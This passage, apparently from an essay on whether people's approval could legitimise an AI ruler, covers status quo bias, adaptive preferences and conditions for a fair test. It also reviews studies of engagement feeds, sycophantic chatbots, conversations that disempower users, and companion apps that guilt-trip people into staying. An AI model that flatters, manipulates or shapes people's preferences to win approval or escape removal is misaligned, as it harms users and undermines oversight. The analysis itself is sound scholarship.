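Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the question by asking students to imagine learning that they had been living in an experience machine all along, and to decide whether to leave it. If people refuse to enter because they value reality, most should choose to leave. In one scenario, students read that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and only 3 of 24 chose to leave. Writers often cite this figure, but the prison exaggerates the effect. In another version, real life was simply unlike the life they knew, and 59 percent chose to stay. When Basil Smith tested a similar version on a more varied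 group in two countries, 71 percent stayed.

| What researchers asked people to decide | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|
| Whether to enter, in Nozick's 1974 scenario | 16% |
| Whether to enter, in a shorter version | 29% |
| Whether to stay, if real life is in prison | 87% |
| Whether to stay, if real life is unlike the life they know (De Brigard) | 59% |
| Whether to stay, in a similar version (Smith) | 71% |
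| Whether a stranger who has spent half his life inside should connect for good | 55% |

De Brigard attributes this to status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for leaving things as they are. People tend to choose reality when they are in it, and the machine when they imagine they are already in it. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still holds that such biases may explain the refusals, and points to the meaning people find in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

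Some of this attachment may be sensible. Smith argues that people who leave the machine lose everyone they know, or at least everyone they think they know. Weijers's later survey, *Experience machine experiments*, explains that wanting to keep existing relationships could be a rational reason to stay. A person who had grown up under an AI ruler might also refuse to leave because her family and friends would not come with her, so her refusal would be weak evidence of what she thought of the ruler.

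Many people also don't accept the scenario as described. In Weijers's survey, about a third of those who refused to enter the machine gave reasons the scenario had ruled out, such as a worry that the machine would break down. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in a study by Guido Löhr, 46 percent of the philosophers who chose reality, and 39 percent of the other people who did, had a similar problem. People who hear about a perfectly reliable AI custodian would probably doubt its reliability too, and they would have better reason to.

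Weijers tried to reduce status quo bias by asking about a stranger, Boris, who had already spent half his time in a machine. Of the participants, 55 percent thought he should connect permanently. In an earlier version, 60 percent thought so, compared with 48 percent when participants did not read about his divided past, which suggests that the status quo affected the result by about 12 percentage points. But even 48 percent is about three times the share of students who would enter the machine themselves. The two scenarios were worded differently, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that people may accept for a stranger what they would refuse for themselves, which is worrying if a few developers decide how an AI will treat everyone else.

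The earlier version also told participants that Boris still made his own decisions inside the machine, whereas the later one said that it only felt to him as if he did. Support for connecting him fell from 60 to 55 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so these students gave no clear sign of caring much whether a stranger's choices were real.

Status quo bias would help any AI that was already in power. Suppose 80 percent of people would vote against handing power to an AI, but after a generation of its rule, 80 percent would vote to keep it. Even if everyone voted sincerely, most of the second majority could be due to habit. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested in 2006 that people can check for this bias by also asking about the opposite change. Approval of an AI ruler would be much more convincing if people outside its rule wanted to enter and people inside did not want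 to leave.

### Choosing an algorithm to decide

People sometimes prefer a machine to a human decision-maker. In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) recruited 212 people in Hamburg, almost all of them students, for an online experiment about dividing money. Twenty of them served as human decision-makers. The others earned tokens through a coin toss, a counting task and a question from an intelligence test, which represented luck, effort and talent. They were then randomly paired six times. Each time, both members of the pair said whether they wanted a person or an algorithm to decide whether to redistribute their tokens. If they disagreed, chance determined whose choice counted.

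The human decision-maker was a stranger who had nothing to gain and was told only to make a fair decision. The researchers described the algorithm as applying the judgements of several hundred people in an earlier survey. If 76 percent of those people would have left a division unchanged, the algorithm had a 76 percent chance of leaving it unchanged.

Participants chose the algorithm in about 64 percent of 1,152 decisions. Chugunova and Luhan had expected them to choose it mainly when a human might be biased. To make bias possible, they told some participants which of two paintings the decision-maker preferred and which one each member of the pair preferred. This made almost no difference. Participants chose the algorithm 63 percent of the time when the human shared only their taste and might favour them, and 65 percent when the human shared only their partner's.

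People who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were more likely to want a human to decide. Chugunova and Luhan also asked participants to rate on seven-point scales how happy they were with each decision and how fair it was. Participants rated human decisions slightly higher, even after the researchers allowed for the outcome. They reacted most strongly against divisions that followed no consistent principle of fairness, which made up 13 percent of the algorithm's decisions and 3 percent of the humans'.

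Majority support for the algorithm is limited evidence of support for AI rule, because the algorithm had no stake in the result, had no goals of its own, and reproduced what other people considered fair. Choosing it was like asking a random member of a large jury to decide each part of the division. Participants could also choose differently for the next pair, and they could lose a few euros at most.

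In 2021, researchers at Spain's IE University asked 2,769 people in eleven countries about reducing the number of members of their national parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to respondents' data. In Europe, 51 percent supported the idea. Support was 66 percent in Spain and 75 percent in China, while 69 percent of British respondents and 60 percent of Americans were opposed. Some supporters may have just wanted fewer politicians. The AI would also share power with elected members, who could presumably vote to remove it.

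Americans are much more cautious about AI that might escape human control. In a poll of 2,000 US adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, about three quarters wanted strong regulation of AI development. Sixty-four percent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5 percent supported fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for such restrictions and chose the questions, but the result is too lopsided for wording alone to explain.

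The institute has also asked visitors to a website what kind of future with AI they want. Those who choose to answer are probably unusually interested in AI, so their answers could not show what the public wants.

These results can be consistent if people are willing to let a machine decide as long as they can overrule or replace it. Chugunova and Luhan's participants could change their minds for the next pair, and a parliament could take back its seats. None of these researchers asked about a ruler that provided well for everyone and nobody could remove. Even a carefully worded question about such a ruler would have to describe conditions respondents have never experienced, and those who believed the description would be trusting the ruler to behave well.

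### Contentment in people with few options

After a takeover, the AI could ask people who had experienced its rule. They would be better informed, but its rule might have shaped their answers. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster compares adaptive preferences to the fox in the fable, who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox's desire shrinks without his choosing or noticing it, which spares him frustration.

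Elster distinguishes this from deliberately learning to want less, as a Stoic or a Buddhist might, and from learning through experience. Suppose a woman who prefers the countryside moves to a city and comes to prefer the city. If she still prefers the city after moving back to the countryside, she has probably learned something about the two places. If she changes her mind each time she moves, her preference may only reflect where she is living. The same test could apply to people who had lived both under an AI's rule and outside it.

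The economist Amartya Sen worried that people in lasting hardship would report less suffering than they had reason to. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5 percent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 percent of widows. Sen argued that widows were a particularly deprived group who had learned to expect little. If he was right, a ruler that allocated medical care according to complaints would have given the widowers priority over the widows.

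Even a custodian that wants people to be happy could either improve their lives until they were satisfied or limit what they knew about until they were satisfied with less. Both methods would produce the same survey results, and the second might be easier. A profit-seeking ruler would have even more reason to use it, because contented people are less likely to resist.

### The kindly master

An AI ruler that never manipulated anyone, provided generously and hardly ever interfered would resemble the kindly slave master that the philosopher Philip Pettit describes in *Republicanism* (1997). The slave may do as he likes, but Pettit argues that he is still unfree because his master could interfere at any time without answering to anyone. On this view, freedom means not being subject to someone else's unchecked power, so good treatment alone does not make a person free.

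Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend a different theory of freedom, reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is. If the master will almost certainly leave the slave alone, the slave has almost all the freedom that a free man has. A neighbour could also attack a free man at any time, and nobody concludes that the free man is a slave.

Pettit answers that on this view a slave could make himself free by flattering his master. Anything that reduced the master's wish to interfere, such as jokes, obedience or a show of gratitude, would make the slave freer. In *With Folded Hands*, Underhill made interference less likely by assuring the humanoids that he was happy, but it would be odd to say that this made him freer.

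The answer is weaker against an AI whose goodwill does not depend on how people behave. Nobody would need to flatter it, and if its values were fixed, its subjects might be safer from interference than the citizens of any democracy. But they could not correct it if its idea of a good life were mistaken, or check for themselves that its values were fixed. People who care only about how they are treated could reasonably accept such a master, while those who want to be able to challenge decisions could reasonably refuse, even if they expected to agree with nearly all of them.

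### When doubt becomes paternalism

Critics of Elster and Sen point out that anyone can dismiss an opinion by calling it adaptive. In *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes discusses disabled people who say they are glad to live as they do, which others often dismiss as a way of coping with misfortune. But people adapt to most facts of their lives, including their height, their sex and the century they were born in, and nobody discounts their contentment with those. Barnes argues that we need an independent reason to think something is bad for people before we can treat their satisfaction with it as a distortion.

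People who accept restrictions may fully understand them. The philosopher Uma Narayan has written about women in a secluded religious community in Delhi who veil in public. They describe the discomfort and the limits on their movement, but they value the standing that veiling gives them and know what they would lose by stopping. Narayan sees them as bargaining under constraints rather than as duped. Forcing them to unveil would take away one of their few options.

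Similarly, an outsider who freed contented people from an AI custodian against their will would be overriding their judgement for their own good, which is what critics accuse the custodian of doing. It is hard to see what would entitle anyone to force them out.

Doubting someone's approval is different from overriding it. A judge who sets aside a confession because the police threatened the suspect decides only that the police cannot rely on what he said. She does not declare him innocent or forbid him to confess again. People can likewise reject an AI's approval ratings as proof of its right to rule, while leaving its subjects to live as they wish. If the subjects' approval is doubtful, the remedy is to give them a better choice and let them make it.

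### What a fair test would require

A fair test would have to meet the three conditions for endorsement in practice: people are informed, they have a real chance to refuse, and the ruler has not manufactured their preferences.

People would need to know that the AI rules them, which Tegmark's protector god hides. They would also need to know what the AI gains from them, what it withholds, and how people live without it. This information would have to come from sources the AI did not control, and people would need to be able to discuss it without the AI listening.

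People have a real chance to refuse only if they have somewhere else to go. If the AI owned all the farmland, people who left would starve, so nearly everyone would vote to stay. The other place would need enough land, energy and medicine for a decent life, and the AI would have to leave it alone permanently. People would also need to be able to leave in groups, since someone who must abandon her children to refuse has hardly any choice. The vote would have to be secret so that fear of the AI did not decide the result.

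The condition about preferences is the hardest to meet, because every upbringing shapes what people want. Amish communities in North America are an imperfect comparison. Many let their teenagers spend time in the wider world before deciding whether to join the church, and roughly 85 percent or more eventually join. These teenagers know something about the alternative and can refuse to join, but they usually leave school after the eighth grade, which makes other careers difficult, and nearly everyone they love is Amish. Their decision deserves respect, and it is much better evidence of endorsement than the approval of people who have never left home, but it doesn't show how many would have chosen Amish life if they had grown up elsewhere.

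A superintelligence could influence people far more effectively than parents or a church can. Even if it were forbidden to use propaganda, it could still influence them by choosing which stories children heard, which friends they met and which ambitions ended in disappointment. A fair test would therefore need to include some people who grew up beyond its influence, and give their answers considerable weight.

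Whether an AI would permit such a test depends on its stake in people. Suppose, with invented figures, that it takes 40 a year from each of 1,000 people, and that a tenth of them would leave if allowed. Its income would fall from 40,000 to 36,000 unless those who stayed became at least 11 percent more productive because they trusted it more. Otherwise it would lose by holding the test, and would probably do better to spend a little making people less inclined to leave. A zookeeper that wanted to see how people develop when left alone might gladly let some go if it could still watch them. A custodian would have a reason to hold the test, since it could learn whether its idea of a good life was right, but one like Williamson's humanoids would refuse because people might get hurt outside.

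Another difficulty is when to ask people. People today can answer before any AI ruler has shaped what they want, but they have to guess what life under it would be like. People who had lived under one for thirty years would know, but it could have shaped what they want in that time. Asking both groups would help, as it did with the experience machine, but the later group would need the power to act on its answer. If the AI already controlled the land, the power stations and the weapons, a vote against it would remove it only if it agreed to go.

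## Evidence from AI products that profit from their users

Users of a social media feed or a chatbot can delete the app, unlike the subjects of an all-powerful AI. The company behind the app still has a stake in its users, because they bring in advertising revenue, subscription fees and data. Researchers can therefore measure how much the things that keep people using a product differ from what they say they want.

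### How a feed learns to serve impulses

Suppose a party guest absent-mindedly eats almost a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that online platforms make the same mistake by inferring what users want from what they do.

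In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. When an item in the feed appeals to the impulsive side, the user goes on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to continue. It also decides whether to open the app, knowing that the impulsive side may take over. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective side's preferences as what the user really wants.

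The reflective side gains v from each item while it is still interested, and gives up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item there is a probability q that it is still interested. There is also a probability p that an item hooks the impulsive side, which the model calls moreishness. On average the reflective side stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items. The user then views another p/(1 − p) items that she gets nothing from, because the impulsive side won't let her stop. The length of an average visit is therefore

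1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p) items,

and the user's net benefit is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the net benefit would be negative, she stays away. The table uses invented numbers, with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items per visit | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Slightly moreish | 0.8 | 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 4/5 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as she will tolerate | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
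| Too moreish | 0.8 | 9/10 | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A company that measured only the length of visits could not distinguish the feed that gives the user a benefit of 10 from the one that gives her none, since she views ten items in both. If it kept making the feed more moreish, it would see visits grow steadily longer until she suddenly quit. When the company can change only moreishness, the feed that keeps her longest always leaves her with no benefit.

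When gripping content is also enjoyable, making a feed more gripping helps the user up to a point and then harms her. The model does not show whether real feeds have passed that point. It assumes that the company wants its users to be better off and makes mistakes only because it can't see how they feel. A custodian AI that judged people's wishes by their behaviour could make the same mistake even if it gained nothing from it.

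### What users say they want to see

Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting how users would react, such as by replying or lingering on a post. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared that ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants read the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

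Overall, participants liked the algorithm's choices slightly more than the latest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political choices less than the latest political tweets, by 0.18. Both differences are small. The algorithm picked tweets that were angrier (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostile to the other political side (by 0.24). Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the site with this ranking, so for political tweets at least, what held people's attention differed somewhat from what they said they wanted.

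Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's tweets by that person's stated wishes. The new ranking was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell substantially without pushing people further towards their own side. They had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected by the algorithm, so a platform could probably do better.

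Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) reports on a later study of 715 X users. The researchers surveyed users on 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and compared posts with their answers instead of asking about each post. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them. The researchers think this happens because people often respond to what they disagree with, and the algorithm treats an angry reply as a sign of interest. This doesn't prove that users would reject those posts, because some may want to know what their opponents are saying.

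*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let participants in experiments with 141 and 250 people decide how much weight a feed should give to various values, and the resulting feeds differed substantially from engagement-based ones. Young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found feeds based on stated preferences more satisfying. Neither result shows that people would spend as much time on such a feed, which is what matters to a company that sells advertising.

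### Time that people would rather not spend

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) summarizes a 2020 experiment that estimated how much social media use comes from weak self-control. The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements, and a phone app recorded the time participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

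The researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. These participants cut their use by 39 percent, or 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that use is partly a habit.

Other participants received a tool for setting daily time limits, which took effect the next day. Without being paid to, 89 percent set limits, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day. They were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, which people who could trust themselves to stop would have no reason to do.

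Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems caused 31 percent of participants' social media use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. The amount varied widely, from less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants to more than 100 minutes for 13 percent.

On these figures, people would choose to spend about two thirds of the time they now spend. Allcott and colleagues estimate that the remaining third costs American users about $20 billion a year in total, while estimates of the value that people get from a single platform run from $50 billion to over $300 billion. People can use something too much and still be better off for having it. The study predates the spread of short videos, which may be harder to put down, and took place during the pandemic, when people spent more time on screens.

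The time limits were also a restriction that people endorsed. Participants set the limits themselves and could change them for the following day. Williamson's humanoids also protected people from their own choices, but the humanoids decided which choices were dangerous.

### A platform that its users would pay to shut down

A person may have enough self-control to leave a platform but stay because everyone else is there. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment that tested this with more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers asked each student to value four weeks without TikTok or Instagram and told them their answers could determine real payments.

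| What would happen for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| The student leaves alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| The student leaves, and the researchers also ask the other participants to leave | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| All participants at the university leave, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average TikTok user would therefore most prefer that nobody had TikTok, then that everyone had it, and would least like to be the only one without it. Taken at face value, being the only one without TikTok is $79 worse than being on a campus where no one has it. The platform causes that loss, and using it recovers $55 of it. An economist who looked only at the $55 would conclude that TikTok was making its users much better off.

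Many users do value the platforms, which an average can hide. About 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users would have paid for everyone to leave. When researchers simply asked whether they would prefer a world without the platform, 33 percent of TikTok users and 57 percent of Instagram users said yes, so the result for TikTok depends heavily on how the question is asked. Only 5 percent of respondents wanted a world without map apps, which suggests that the students were not just expressing a dislike of technology.

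The sample probably overstates the discontent. An earlier account, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), reports that only 57 percent of those who began the TikTok survey and 46 percent of those who began the Instagram one agreed to take part in the deactivation study. People who enjoy a platform may be less willing to consider giving it up. The researchers told students that the joint deactivation would happen only if two thirds of the university signed up, and students put the chance of this at about 45 percent for Instagram. But those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less.

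Fear of missing out was the most common reason users gave for staying on a platform they wished would disappear. A company can therefore keep people without improving its product, by making life worse for those who leave. Bursztyn and colleagues mention phone messages that appear in a different colour when the sender has another brand of phone. A ruler that let people leave one at a time could similarly keep most of them by making anyone who left lose touch with everyone else.

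### Flattery that users rate highly

Chatbots can learn more directly to please people. In a common training method, people rate or compare a chatbot's answers, and developers train a second system, called a preference model, to predict their judgments. The developers then adjust the chatbot to give answers that the preference model scores highly. If people prefer flattering answers, the chatbot can learn to flatter them.

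Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested eleven AI models then in use. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers selected 2,000 posts where the forum had voted that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models told 51 percent of these posters that they were not at fault.

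In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that researchers had set up either to affirm users' actions or not to affirm them. After eight rounds, users of the affirming chatbot rated themselves 25 percent more in the right than the others did, and were 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues reported similar effects in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the version they published in *Science* in March 2026.

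These experiments measured what people intended to do after one conversation, not whether they apologized or returned to the chatbot. But people rated advice higher when it made them less willing to mend a quarrel, which suggests that satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a chatbot helps its users.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, including users' thumbs-up ratings. Complaints from users helped prompt the withdrawal. In August 2025, however, users protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model many of them found warmer, and the company restored it for paying customers. Pressure from customers can therefore discourage flattery or encourage it.

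### Conversations in which people hand over their judgment

Some users let a chatbot decide what is true, who is right or what to do. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had an AI model classify the conversations and summarize the patterns it found.

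Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgments with Claude's, or lead them to act against their own values. In some, Claude confirmed a user's belief that a network of people was spying on them. In others, users asked Claude whether a partner was abusive and accepted its verdict, or sent romantic messages written entirely by Claude. Some later regretted the messages, and the summaries include the phrase "it wasn't me".

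Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude could seriously distort a user's view of reality, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent). Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software, which made up about 40 percent of all use. A chatbot helping someone fix a program has little opportunity to replace the person's values, and the person can soon see whether the program works.

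The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average when users showed signs of having acted on Claude's words, or adopted its moral judgments, against their own values. Many of these users had expressed regret. But users who had come to believe something false gave a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, presumably because they did not know it was false.

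Users may therefore give their highest approval ratings right after the conversations they have most reason to regret later, and they may continue to approve if they never find out what went wrong. An AI ruler's approval ratings could be high for the same reason.

The ratings are weaker evidence than they may appear. Users chose which conversations to rate and gave each a single rating, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer. Some may have had good reasons to defer, as a patient does to a doctor. Cases also became more common in the rated conversations during 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of people who left ratings had changed.

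Another test suggests that developers can keep a chatbot from fully adopting the pattern in users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgment, generated 32 answers to each, and used a preference model to select among them. Anthropic had trained that model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The selected answers were about as disempowering as the full set, so the model did not reinforce the pattern in users' ratings but did little to correct it.

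### Companions that resist goodbyes

Companion apps offer a simulated friend or partner, so the companies behind them lose money when users stop talking to them. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on six such apps. Five of the apps responded to an average of about 37 percent of goodbyes with guilt, a hint of something the user would miss, or another tactic to prolong the conversation, though the rate varied widely from app to app. In experiments, these tactics increased the number of messages people sent after saying goodbye by up to 14 times.

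People mostly stayed out of curiosity or annoyance, not enjoyment. The tactics also made them more likely to say they would leave the app for good, especially when the companion sounded needy or controlling. A company that counted messages would at first see only that people stayed. The sixth app, which was designed for well-being, used none of these tactics, so companies can choose whether to use them.

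Evidence on longer use is harder to interpret. In 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI reported a four-week trial in which 981 adults used ChatGPT by text or voice, with different kinds of conversation. Those who used it most each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot, not the amount of use, so lonely people may have used it more.

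Chatbots can also help. De Freitas and colleagues found in separate experiments that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. In a 2025 trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built, depressive symptoms fell by about half over four weeks among participants with depression, considerably more than among people on a waiting list. Therabot's developers wanted users to recover and had no revenue to lose when users stopped needing it.

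### When serving users pays

A company can sometimes earn more by giving people what they would choose on reflection. In 2015, Google researchers reported that people who saw many poor advertisements gradually learned to ignore all advertisements. Google then halved the number of advertisements in mobile search results, expecting that users would become more willing to click and that this would eventually make up for the lost revenue. When Facebook sent some users fewer notifications, they visited less at first, but after about a year they were using the app more than before.

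In both cases, the company had to accept a loss before a gain, so patience mattered, as it does for Olson's bandit. A manager who judged the notifications by one month's figures would have gone back to sending more. The gain also depended on users being able to ignore the advertisements or the app. Patience would not have led either company to make a change that users valued but that didn't affect their behaviour.

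### What changes when people cannot leave

In the engagement model, the company stops making the feed more moreish at p = 5/6, because beyond that point the user would stay away. If she could not stay away, the company could raise p to 0.95, and she would view 24 items per visit instead of 10. Her net benefit would fall from 0 to −14, leaving her much worse off than if the feed did not exist. Being able to leave protects her from that outcome, though it does not guarantee her a good feed.

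Competition protects users of AI products less than it protects people in Thompson's model, who know what each AI has taken from them and move their production away from the one that takes the most. Cheng and colleagues' participants, by contrast, trusted the flattering chatbot more. If people can't see a harm, or enjoy what causes it, competition can reward the company that does the most harm.

Companies also answer to courts and legislators. Allcott and colleagues note that in March 2026 Meta and Google were found liable in an American case for deliberately designing addictive platforms. A 2025 California law requires companion chatbots to tell people they are talking to an AI when they might think otherwise, and to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. Such measures can address harms that customers overlook, but a ruler with complete power could ignore courts and laws.

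The harms that carried over would also depend on what the ruler wanted from people. An AI that needed people to produce zinc would want them to work rather than spend time on their phones. One that wanted approval would have much the same reason to flatter people as a chatbot trained on ratings, and a zookeeper AI that found quarrels interesting might provoke them, as social media feeds do. These last two rulers could flatter or provoke people far more effectively than any current product, because they would know each person better and could change much more than what appears on a screen.

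Outside researchers discovered much of the gap between what people use and what they endorse because they could collect their own evidence. Participants in Milli and colleagues' study installed a browser extension that copied their feeds, and those in Allcott and colleagues' study let an app track their phone use. An AI ruler could refuse its subjects that kind of access.
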